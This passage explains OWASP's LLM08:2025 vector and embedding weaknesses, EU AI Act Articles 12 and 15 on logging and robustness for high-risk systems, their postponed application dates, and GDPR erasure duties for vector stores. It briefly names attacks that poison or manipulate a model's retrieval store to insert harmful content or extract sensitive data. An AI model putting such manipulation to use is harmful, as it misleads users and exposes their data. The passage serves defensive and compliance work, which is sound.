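OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* is also advisory. It belongs to a list of ten risks for applications built on language models, and security teams use that list as a checklist. The entry covers weaknesses in how systems generate, store or retrieve vectors, which attackers can use to insert harmful content, manipulate answers or read sensitive information. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition keeps all ten categories but reorders eight, so the number LLM08 may be out of date.

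### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act is binding, but it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. It specifies log fields only for certain biometric identification systems, and does not say whether other high-risk systems must log the passages they retrieve.

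Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their outputs, with measures against data poisoning where appropriate. The article describes data poisoning as manipulation of training data and doesn't mention knowledge stores, but the general duty to protect outputs seems broad enough to cover them.

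Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment or education, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. An assistant that only explains tax deadlines would probably not count as high-risk, so even a tax office in the EU might never have to comply with either article.

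The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already applies to personal data in a knowledge store, and its Article 17 gives people the right, under certain conditions, to have their data erased without undue delay. Chakraborttii and colleagues argue that merely marking a vector as deleted may not satisfy this right. They cite no court decision on this, but an office that deletes a taxpayer's letter has good reason to check whether the letter's vector is gone too.
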